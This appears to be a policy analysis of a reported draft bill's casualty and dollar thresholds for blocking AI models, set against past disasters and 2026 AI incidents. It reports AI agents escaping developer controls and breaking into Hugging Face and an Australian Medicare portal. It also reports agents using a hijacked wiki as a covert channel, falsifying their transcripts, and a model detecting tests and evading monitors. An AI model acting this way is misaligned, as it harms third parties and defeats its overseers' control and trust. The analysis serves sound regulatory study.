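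LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that about 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. They also used four accounts on four other services, where OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm.

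The break-in fits two of the listed causes, since it was a cyberattack and the models had escaped their developer's controls. It falls far short of both figures. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". The published accounts give no total cost, but even at an implausibly high $5 million for each of the 41 servers, the total would be $205 million.

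Commerce would also have had trouble finding a model to block. The draft covers models that a developer uses only internally, which includes the prototype, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype by 28 July. OpenAI had released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July. To block it, Commerce would have had to show that the public version was dangerous with its filters on.

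In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported.

### The Medicare portal and smaller breaches

An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June, though the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister presented to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

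OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created one small test file on the server. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government also mentioned non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to disclose it.

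This was a cyberattack even under SB 53's narrow definition, because no person directed it. The reported wording of Anthropic's draft doesn't limit the count to harm inside the United States, so the location probably wouldn't matter. But nobody was hurt, and the known cost was mainly the time officials spent investigating.

In May of that year, OpenAI's agents also flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The leak affected more than 50 people, but having a private image exposed does not seem to be the kind of serious injury the threshold covers. The single-incident rule would stop Commerce from adding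 these breaches together, and even their combined harm would be small.

### The deaths in the lawsuits

Harrison Dupré's (2026) *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* reports that by early September, OpenAI was fighting more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, 37 of the claims concern a single event, the February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, so the number of lawsuits is not a death toll.

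The 18-year-old attacker in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting killed eight people and wounded 27. Months earlier, OpenAI had considered warning the police about her conversations with ChatGPT, which contained graphic descriptions of mass violence. It closed her account instead, and she opened another. Survivors say that OpenAI knew she was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

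Even if every wound was serious, the shooting caused 35 casualties, 16 fewer than the threshold requires. Sixty casualties would not have been enough either, because the attacker used guns and nobody has suggested that ChatGPT evaded OpenAI's control. A law that required developers to report credible threats to the police would have been far more useful here than a power to block models.

Most of the other published cases involve one or two deaths. Edelson PC (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm, says its December 2025 suit was the first wrongful death case to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The firm alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a Connecticut man's paranoid delusions about his 83-year-old mother before he killed her and himself. The firm later sued over the suicide of a 36-year-old man who had used Google's Gemini. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that brings such cases, announced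 another suit against OpenAI in October over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and it is hard to prove how much a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

A chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could plausibly cause more than 50 deaths even if no single incident killed more than one person. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users might be discussing suicide, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. If its answers led one in 20,000 of them to die by suicide, that would be 60 deaths. The one-in-20,000 rate is invented, and ChatGPT may also talk some people out of suicide.

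State officials can use other laws to pursue harms below the threshold. On 14 October, two days before Politico published the draft, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints about suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. The attorneys general also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. They could sue without showing 51 casualties or a risk of them. This supports Anthropic's argument that other laws can deal with such harms, although these suits came after the harm.

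### How older disasters would have fared

The 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in American history, killed five people and made 17 others ill. That is at most 22 casualties, well below the 50-casualty threshold, and half of the patients had the skin form of the disease, which doctors can usually cure.

Whether the 2001 anthrax letters caused more than $1 billion in damage depends on which costs are counted. A 2012 study by Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia put the cost of decontaminating buildings at about $320 million, while the FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion. The sender mailed the letters in two batches, three weeks apart, so a developer's lawyers could argue that there were two incidents, each with fewer casualties and lower costs.

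The threshold concerns risk, and the 2001 anthrax letters risked many more casualties than they caused. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days because they might have inhaled spores. Anyone who had known about the letters in advance could reasonably have forecast more than 50 casualties.

In 1984, members of a religious cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, the biological attack that has made the most Americans ill. It sickened 751 people and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. Even if a court had counted all 45 as seriously injured, the attack would have fallen six short of the bill's casualty threshold.

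The 1995 Tokyo sarin attack would probably have met the casualty threshold, but it would not have qualified because sarin is a chemical weapon and the reported list includes only biological ones. Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent on underground trains, killing at least 12 people. Doctors classed 54 patients as severely or critically ill. Around 5,500 people sought treatment, but many had minor symptoms or none, so counting only those "seriously" injured greatly lowers the total.

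Two years before the sarin attack, the same cult sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop without infecting anyone, partly because it had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Someone with the right training might have noticed the mistake, and biosecurity researchers fear that an AI model could provide this kind of help.

Cyberattacks have been much more expensive. WannaCry, malicious software that locked files and demanded payment, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at around $4 billion. English hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, though a later study of hospital records found no increase in deaths. A month later, Russian military hackers released NotPetya in Ukraine. It wiped computers around the world, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion.

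In 2025, hackers stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, or roughly $2.5 billion, mostly from lost production at the company and its suppliers.

The table applies the draft's figures to what happened in each case. For the older disasters, it assumes that an AI model had made the attack possible. It also assumes that a cyberattack directed by people would count, which is still unclear. The dollar test covers only damage to or loss of property.

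| Event | Killed or seriously injured | Cost | Listed cause? | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | None reported | No total published, but limited | Yes | No |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | None reported | No total published, but small | Yes | No |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | 35 at most | No estimate | No | No |
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | 45 at most | No estimate | Yes | No |
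| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | More than 50 | No estimate | No, a chemical weapon | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22 at most | $320 million for decontamination; over $1 billion by the FBI's estimate | Yes | Only if the wider costs count |
| WannaCry, 2017 | None established | About $4 billion or more | Yes | Uncertain |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None established | About $10 billion | Yes | Probably, if wiped data count as property |
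| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | None reported | About $2.5 billion | Yes | Probably not |

### Money for cyberattacks, people for pathogens

The headline costs suggest that a cyberattack can reach $1 billion far more easily than 51 casualties. Hannah Neprash and two other health economists estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, from 2016 to 2021. That total is about the size of the bill's casualty threshold, but it counts only Medicare patients and is spread over many attacks and more than five years. A cyberattack on a chemical plant, or on a power grid in winter, could kill many people at once, but no known attack has done so.

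However, the property rule makes the dollar test harder to meet than those costs suggest. Most of the Jaguar Land Rover losses were cars that the company and its suppliers did not make. Companies hit by NotPetya also lost a great deal of business, but the attack wiped their computers too. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. If a court accepted destroyed data as property, property damage would have to make up only a tenth of the White House's $10 billion estimate for NotPetya to meet the test. For WannaCry, the share would be a quarter. For Jaguar Land Rover, it would be about 40%, which seems out of reach.

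For cyberattacks, the definition of damage matters more than the dollar figure. Cutting the threshold from $1 billion to $500 million might still exclude an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover. Counting lost income would bring all three cyberattacks in the table over the threshold, even at $1 billion. That might be too broad for a power to block models, since lost income adds up quickly whenever a large company closes for a few weeks, even if it recovers fully. A compromise would be to count lost income only when an attack stops an essential service such as electricity or hospital care.

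A biological weapon would usually meet the casualty test more easily than the $1 billion test. A contagious disease could cause 50 casualties in its first weeks and eventually cost trillions of dollars without damaging any property, because it harms people and keeps them away from work. The casualties alone would meet the threshold, even if a developer won every argument about the $1 billion.

The anthrax letters are an exception. They infected few people, but the spores survive for years and made buildings unusable. Farm animal diseases are another. Britain's natural outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 led to the slaughter of more than six million animals and cost about £8 billion, with almost no direct effect on human health. Animals are property, so a deliberate release of the virus could meet the $1 billion threshold through property damage alone, provided the draft's "biological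 weapon" includes agents aimed at livestock, as other federal law on biological weapons does.

### Why the figures do not price a life

Caitlin Johnstone accused Anthropic of valuing a human life at $20 million, which is $1 billion divided by 50. US agencies use a figure of this kind, called the value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that value for 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard value, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, is roughly $12 million after inflation.

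By the Transportation Department's figure, 51 deaths are equivalent to about $700 million, and it would take 73 to reach $1 billion. The department values injuries as fractions of a death. A "serious" injury counts for 10.5%, or about $1.4 million, so 51 of them would come to about $73 million. By this measure, it always takes less harm to meet the casualty test than the dollar test, and sometimes much less. If anything, the two thresholds suggest that the drafters gave people more weight than property.

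But neither Anthropic nor California's legislature set a rate for converting casualties into dollars. Commerce has to meet only one of the two tests, so a judge who found a risk of 51 deaths would not need to estimate the damage. A conversion rate would let the judge add the two harms together. Suppose an attack threatens 30 casualties and $500 million in damage, which meets neither test in the draft. At $20 million a person, the casualties would count as $600 million and the total would be $1.1 billion, enough for a blocking order.

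Treating 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion, so that injuries and damage could be added together, would make models easier to block. This combined test would have some advantages, since real attacks on factories or power stations would probably both hurt people and destroy equipment. But it would also require a judge to put a price on injuries in open court, which few legislators would want to defend. Lowering both figures would be a simpler way to catch these mixed cases.

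### Small breaches as evidence of larger risks

A defender of the threshold can reply that the 2026 incidents did not have to cause 50 casualties to be useful to the government, because the draft is concerned with what a model might do next. Investigators likewise learn something about the chance of a crash when two airliners nearly collide. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face breach "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Commerce could cite that sentence in court, along with the costs of NotPetya, and argue that a model able to break into two companies to get test answers could do far more damage with a different goal.

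This is a good reply for the break-ins, but it has limits. Arnold and Llerena want much broader reporting of AI incidents, but even they call the Hugging Face breach "quite attenuated" from the mass injury or property damage that state laws describe. A developer's lawyers would quote them. The Medicare breach is even weaker evidence, because the agent exploited a flaw in one public website and stopped after retrieving data. The reply does not help with suicides or shootings, which do not come from a listed cause.

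It also assumes that the government would hear about small incidents, but state law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena examined the reporting rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to 50 casualties or $1 billion, so they did not apply to the breach.

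The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to produce it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the models had been deceptive, since they might simply have used every available means of solving the problem, and the public accounts did not show whether they had hidden what they were doing. LawAI later noted that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to show. The breach probably counted as outside such an evaluation, because OpenAI had set out to test hacking in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially higher risk was the hardest to meet, because almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the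 risk somewhat and this incident had done little damage. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the incident "arguably" did not meet it.

In addition, California's SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and the public data do not show whether the prototype mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold.

OpenAI reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, though it was also unclear whether EU law required it to. LawAI explains that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, and that the only one that plausibly fitted the breach was serious harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

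Anthropic's draft might not have done better. If its reporting rules follow the company's June framework, developers must report a loss of control only if it injures someone, and whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported would again depend on the clause about deception. Commerce might then lack the evidence that the defence of the threshold relies on, unless an evaluator found it or the developer volunteered it.

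LawAI has proposed a remedy for California, where an executive order directed state agencies to recommend changes to the law. Developers would have to report an autonomous cyberattack, a model's escape from its developer's controls or the theft of an unreleased model's weights, even if no harm resulted. They would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to, if it fell within the law's categories of catastrophic risk. The state could add new kinds of incident by regulation.

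These changes would require reports after a single death or injury, or even without any harm, and would not change the definition of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest keeping today's narrower categories for more onerous disclosures. They were not writing about a power to block models, but the same reasoning could justify a high threshold for blocking and a very low one for reporting, as long as the reports came quickly. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after its agent got in.

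## Whether an imminent risk can be proved before the harm

Even if Commerce heard about every breach within days, its lawyers would still have to persuade a judge that something much worse was imminent. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic compared the speed he wanted from the courts with emergency action under workplace-safety and chemical law. The comparison is useful because both laws depend on the word "imminent", which agencies and courts have applied since the 1970s, though neither law sets a number of casualties.

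### Dangerous workplaces

Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a federal judge restrain a dangerous workplace practice at the Secretary of Labor's request. The section, reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, requires a danger that could "reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm", either immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Ordinary enforcement means a citation and a deadline for repairs, and an employer can delay the deadline by contesting the citation. An unsupported trench could therefore qualify even if it would probably hold today and only one worker is in it.

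OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the guide for inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, counts exposure to a toxic substance that will shorten a worker's life as an imminent danger, even "though the resulting harm may not manifest itself immediately". A worker who breathes a poisonous dust this week can therefore be in imminent danger from a disease that appears years later.

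Under the manual, inspectors are to arrive on the day they hear of an imminent danger, or the next day at the latest. They ask the employer to fix the hazard or move people away from it, but they can't close the site. If the employer refuses, they can post a warning notice while the agency considers going to court. A judge can then issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, but it lasts five days at most. One official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the agency could usually get an injunction within 24 hours.

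In GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990), OSHA inspectors said that employers generally fix imminent dangers quickly. Most cases therefore probably never reach a judge. But inspectors also reported that workers got hurt while OSHA was trying to have a hazard removed, and almost 80% of the inspectors wanted the power to shut down a danger themselves.

Mine inspectors already had that power and used it about 1,200 times in some 97,000 inspections in fiscal year 1988. California's workplace inspectors used a similar power 72 times in about 18,600 inspections the year before. GAO found little evidence in either record that inspectors would abuse it. By 1992 at least eight states had comparable powers, according to GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992). But a shutdown could involve only switching off one machine with a missing guard, so these figures are weak evidence of how officials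 would handle a model that millions of people use.

Section 13 also lets a worker who may be injured sue to make the Secretary go to court if the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to do so. The accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such right against Commerce. In practice, the workers' right has been weak. Fisher Phillips' *Workers Aim to Outmaneuver OSHA and Seek Court Relief* describes the first case in which a federal appeals court decided when workers could use it. The workers lost in 2023 because the court held that their suit could not continue once the agency had finished its own enforcement proceedings.

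### Dangerous chemicals

Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a comparable power over chemicals. The agency can ask a federal judge to order a seizure, a recall or other relief if a chemical presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of "serious or widespread injury". Under the statute, a risk is imminent if the injury is likely to happen before the EPA could finish a regulation to prevent it. Those regulations can take several years, so a risk can count as imminent even if the injury is years away. Section 7 has no special rule on orders without notice, but the ordinary federal rule lets a judge issue one for up to 14 days if waiting would cause irreparable harm.

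Congress anticipated the confusion between an imminent risk and an imminent injury. The committee that settled the final text of the act wrote that the risk had to be imminent, but "the physical manifestations of the injury itself need not be" (quoted in Walker and Eisenfeld, *How to Handle Difficult Chemicals*, 1994). If Anthropic's draft contained that language, a developer could not defeat Commerce simply by showing that an attack was still a year away.

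Courts have read similar wording in pesticide law just as broadly. In 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington, which would also hear appeals over blocking orders, held that a substantial likelihood of serious harm "during the year or two" that the normal procedure would take was enough to make a hazard imminent, even without a crisis. The same court later accepted animal experiments as evidence. Commerce could argue that evaluating a model is similar, because both are controlled tests from which experts infer a danger to people. But in the pesticide cases the judges were only reviewing a finding the EPA had already made. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce.

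Despite the broad definition, the EPA hardly used its power over chemicals. By 1994 it had referred five cases to the Justice Department, and only one had led to a court ruling. In that case, electrical equipment owned by the power company Commonwealth Edison had leaked PCBs, which are toxic, long-lasting industrial chemicals. The company cleaned up the oil it could see but didn't test whether the sites were safe. In 1985 a judge held that the spills could be an imminent hazard, even though the EPA already regulated PCBs. OpenJurist's *Imminent hazards* counts 30 court decisions that cite the section, but many mention it only in passing. The leading decision comes from a dispute over hazardous waste under a different law.

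Walker and Eisenfeld blame this record more on the bureaucracy than on the legal standard. As the EPA's enforcement counsel for chemical law, Walker knew the process well, but he also had a professional interest in seeing the power used. One busy senior official had to decide whether a hazard was imminent. The Justice Department then had 60 days to review the case and preferred cases it was confident of winning. The EPA avoided making findings that might not lead to a case, and it never published guidelines on what would count as proof.

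Cimino's test is that the bar must not stop the government from using the power when it needs to. The chemical law he offered as a model came close to failing that test in its first 17 years. Not using the power may sometimes have been harmless, because the EPA had other ways to control chemicals. Commerce would have fewer alternatives and, like the EPA, normally depends on Justice Department lawyers in court.

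### What "imminent" is measured against

Both laws define a danger as imminent if it could cause harm before a slower procedure, such as a citation or a regulation, could prevent it, and they grant an emergency power for those cases. Anthropic's draft, as reported, gives Commerce no slower procedure. The department can't set safety standards for models or order a developer to improve a filter, so a judge who wanted to follow the older laws would have to decide what to compare the timing of the harm with.

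Congress could solve this by defining "imminent." For example, a risk could count as imminent if the harm is likely before the model's next scheduled evaluation, or before the developer could put adequate safeguards in place. Without a definition, a judge might use the word's ordinary meaning and expect evidence that an attack was close.

Mowshowitz rejects Cimino's comparison with workplaces and chemicals because those pose ordinary dangers, where weighing harms against benefits makes sense. He adds that section 13 already amounts to taking something down first and arguing about it later, "with a fig leaf". That is a fair description of an order issued without notice, except that a judge still has to approve the order before anything stops.

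He underrates the older laws' handling of costs. Since 2016, the chemical law has excluded "costs or other nonrisk factors" from the decision on whether a hazard is imminent and unreasonable. A judge may still consider the manufacturer's losses when choosing a remedy, but not when deciding whether the chemical is such a hazard. Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer and its users. It is hard to see why a model that might help cause an epidemic should be treated more leniently than an ordinary solvent.

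### What an evaluation can show

A workplace inspector can photograph an unsafe trench, but an evaluator has to infer a model's danger from tests of its capabilities and safeguards. To test capabilities, the evaluator might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure or break into a practice network. To test safeguards, the evaluator tries to get the same help from the version that customers use. If the model succeeds and the safeguards fail, the tests would show that a determined attacker could get useful help from the model, but seldom when an attack might happen or how many people it would hurt.

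The missing information, how often groups try, can change the answer enormously. As an invented example, suppose tests suggest that a group trying to make a pathogen would succeed 5% of the time with a model's help. If ten groups make a serious attempt every year, the yearly chance of at least one success is about 40%. If one group tries every 50 years, it is 1 in 1,000. The evaluator's results would be the same in both cases. An intelligence agency might know something about the number of groups, but an evaluator working inside a laboratory almost certainly would not.

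Direct experiments on people are better evidence than tests of the model alone, but they are slow and can be inconclusive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pooling the separate tasks gave an estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from somewhat less likely to about 2.6 times as likely.

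In court, a developer would cite the first result and Commerce would cite the second. Neither would be much evidence about a model released in late 2026. The novices worked in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had moved on to more capable models. If a judge insisted on a new study of the model in dispute, the public could be using that model for months before the results were available.

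Developers have to make these judgments without waiting for such trials. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its own two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed when he reviewed the release, but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

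A known pathogen could easily hurt more than 50 people, so a model at the lower threshold may already have the kind of capability the draft bill addresses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using that capability. If Commerce tried to block a model like this, the main argument would be over those safeguards. Evidence that ordinary users could get past them would help the government far more than another test of the model's capabilities.

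Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, reported more of these signs than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is a serious problem for evidence about loss of control, because evaluators need to know how a model will behave when it doesn't detect a test. A model that behaves well only during tests would look safer than it is. If it did something alarming, the developer's lawyers could argue that it had detected an artificial situation and was acting out a role. Commerce would carry the burden of proof, so doubt about either result would favour the developer.

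The government would probably have its best chance of proving an imminent risk in a case about cyberattacks. An evaluator can run an attack against a copy of a real system and show the judge that it works, whereas a comparable test of a biological attack would require releasing a pathogen. The judge would still need to know which real systems had the same flaw, whether their owners would repair it in time, and how people would be harmed if it weren't repaired. Engineers at hospitals and power stations could answer some of those questions.

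### A million deaths or forty casualties

Suppose one model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, and a second is almost certain to enable a cyberattack on a hospital that will kill or seriously injure 40 people next week. The first model's expected toll is the chance multiplied by the deaths, or 1,000 deaths. This is the average toll if the same situation occurred many times. The table applies four possible tests to the two models.

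| Test | Small chance of a million deaths | Near-certain 40 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Large enough, but perhaps not imminent | Imminent, but too small |
| Serious injury is likely soon, as in the chemical law | No | Yes |
| More than 50 expected casualties | Yes, with at least 1,000 | No, with about 40 |
| Dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards | Yes, if tests show both | Yes, if tests show both |

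Under the draft, the government might be unable to block either model. The hospital attack falls eleven casualties short of the threshold. The epidemic is far above it, and the reported wording includes no minimum probability of harm, but a developer could argue that a 1-in-1,000 chance with no date isn't imminent.

The chemical law's approach would cover the hospital attack but probably not the epidemic, because a 1-in-1,000 chance isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense. That is a strange result for a law about catastrophes, because the epidemic has the larger expected loss. The Transportation Department values preventing a death at $13.7 million. At that value, the hospital attack would cause a loss of about $550 million if all 40 people died, while the epidemic's 1,000 expected deaths amount to $13.7 billion.

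An expected-harm test ranks the risks correctly. The federal appeals court in Washington used similar reasoning in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 case about lead in petrol, when it held that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public just as a larger chance of a smaller harm can. Congress could write the same principle into a power to block models. It would still need to set the threshold below 50 to cover the hospital attack, which has 40 expected casualties.

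The probability is hard to establish. If the developer's expert put the chance of the epidemic at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would fall from 1,000 deaths to 10, and the judge would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates. Even a tiny probability can put the expected toll over the threshold if the possible harm is large enough. A 1-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to 80 expected deaths, which is above a threshold of 50. An official could make that argument about almost any frontier model, and nobody could prove the probability wrong.

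A test based on capability would avoid these estimates. Commerce would have to show that the model could substantially help with a listed kind of attack and that its safeguards would not reliably prevent this. Evaluators can measure both before anyone is hurt. The test would also match Cimino's description of the draft's aim, which mentions dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards but not imminence.

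Capability tests also have a weakness, because someone has to decide how much help to an attacker is too much. A model that explains textbook microbiology gives a would-be attacker some help, as the textbook itself does. A loose standard could let the government block useful models that add almost nothing to the danger. Congress or an agency would have to define the capabilities in some detail and revise the definitions as the science changed, but the draft gives Commerce no power to do this.

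### The case for a demanding standard

If dangerous models are rare, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous enough to block, a test that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 others. If judges blocked every flagged model, more than four in five of their orders would be mistakes. These rates are invented too, but they show why a court should want more than one alarming result.

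Wrongly blocking a model can also lead to deaths. Security teams use frontier models to find flaws before attackers do, and hospitals may come to rely on them. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes a critic who warned that requiring government approval before release would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and give regulators too much power. The critic was discussing a broader system than the one in Anthropic's draft, but a power to block models on weak evidence could still have some of the same effects, because developers would hold back products that an official might dislike.

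The mine inspectors' record is only somewhat reassuring about abuse. They closed machines and tunnels belonging to many employers, mostly over hazards that anyone on the site could see. A dispute over a frontier model would involve one of a handful of companies, evidence that few people understand, and possibly an administration that was already fighting the company over something else. A judge who has to read the evidence and give reasons is a real protection in that situation.

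In most civil cases, a party has to show that its version of the facts is probably true. Here the government would have to show that a risk probably exists, which it could do even if the harm itself is unlikely. For example, if a judge were 90% sure that a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic, the government would have met its burden of proof. Whether that risk is large enough to act on is a separate decision, which Congress could make in the statute.

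The evidence a court demands could also depend on how long the order would last. A mistaken five-day order does much less damage than a mistaken year-long one, so a judge could reasonably grant the shorter order on weaker evidence. Under a rule like section 13's, Commerce might get a pause of a few days by showing that a model had a dangerous capability and that its safeguards had just failed. To extend the pause, it would have to prove the risk at a full hearing with the developer present. The developer could sometimes repair the safeguards within those few days, much as most employers fix a hazard before a judge has to rule on it.

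## What sets off government action in rival federal bills and in the EU

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the House in July, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, without going to a judge. The bill names the same amount of harm as Anthropic's draft, but it differs in who acts and how quickly, and it requires less proof.

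Two proposals from around the start of December 2026 rely on government approval or government safety standards instead. The EU's AI Act, which is already in force, starts from the amount of computation used to train a model.

### Emergency orders by an agency

Under the July bill, the Secretary would first issue a provisional order. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he could skip both if he explained in writing why the risk was too imminent for him to wait. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, which the department itself would hold, and the Secretary would have 30 days to rule. He could then issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it if he made a new finding. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

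A developer could challenge the order in court only once it was final. The judge would apply the usual deferential test for agency decisions and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question afresh before the developer had to stop anything.

A developer that requested a hearing on the first day might have to wait until day 31 for a ruling before going to court, and the court would then have 10 days just to set a timetable. A provisional order that lasted only as long as the June controls on Fable 5 would end before any court could review the evidence for it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, as Anthropic argued about the Pentagon's designation, might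 not fit that exception.

The July bill includes only half of Mowshowitz's plan. The government could block a model first, but the developer would have no quick route to court. The bill's other protections are mostly paperwork, though some of it is useful. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and publish final orders, and could issue a second provisional order against the same activity only on the basis of materially different facts.

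The House bill would protect Anthropic better than Anthropic's own draft in one respect. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an action that bypassed this procedure. The bill would have barred Commerce from using export controls against Fable 5 on that ground, which Anthropic's draft would still allow. But the rule depends on the reason an official gives, so an official who cited foreign access to American technology rather than imminent catastrophe could probably still use export controls.

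The same wording leaves other regulators with more power to act. The Federal Trade Commission could still order a company that deceived consumers to delete a model, an order that the reported terms of Anthropic's draft might prevent.

The House bill also handles milder remedies more sensibly than Anthropic's draft. An order could cover only certain users, uses or means of access, or could apply only while specified safeguards were missing. Commerce could therefore stop a developer from offering a model without a working filter and leave the rest of its business alone. The Secretary would have to describe any fix that would remove the danger, but could issue the order even if a fix existed. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

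The list of causes is also longer. It includes a model's help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, such as a nerve agent, and with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. The cyber weapon provision would cover at least some attacks directed by a criminal gang. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic's draft would cover such attacks.

A near-certain cyberattack with 40 casualties would fall below the thresholds for both an emergency order under the House bill and a blocking order under the draft. The Secretary might be able to issue an emergency order over a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic, because he could argue that the risk is already present. A judge who disagreed with him about the odds would still have to uphold the order if his reasoning was sound.

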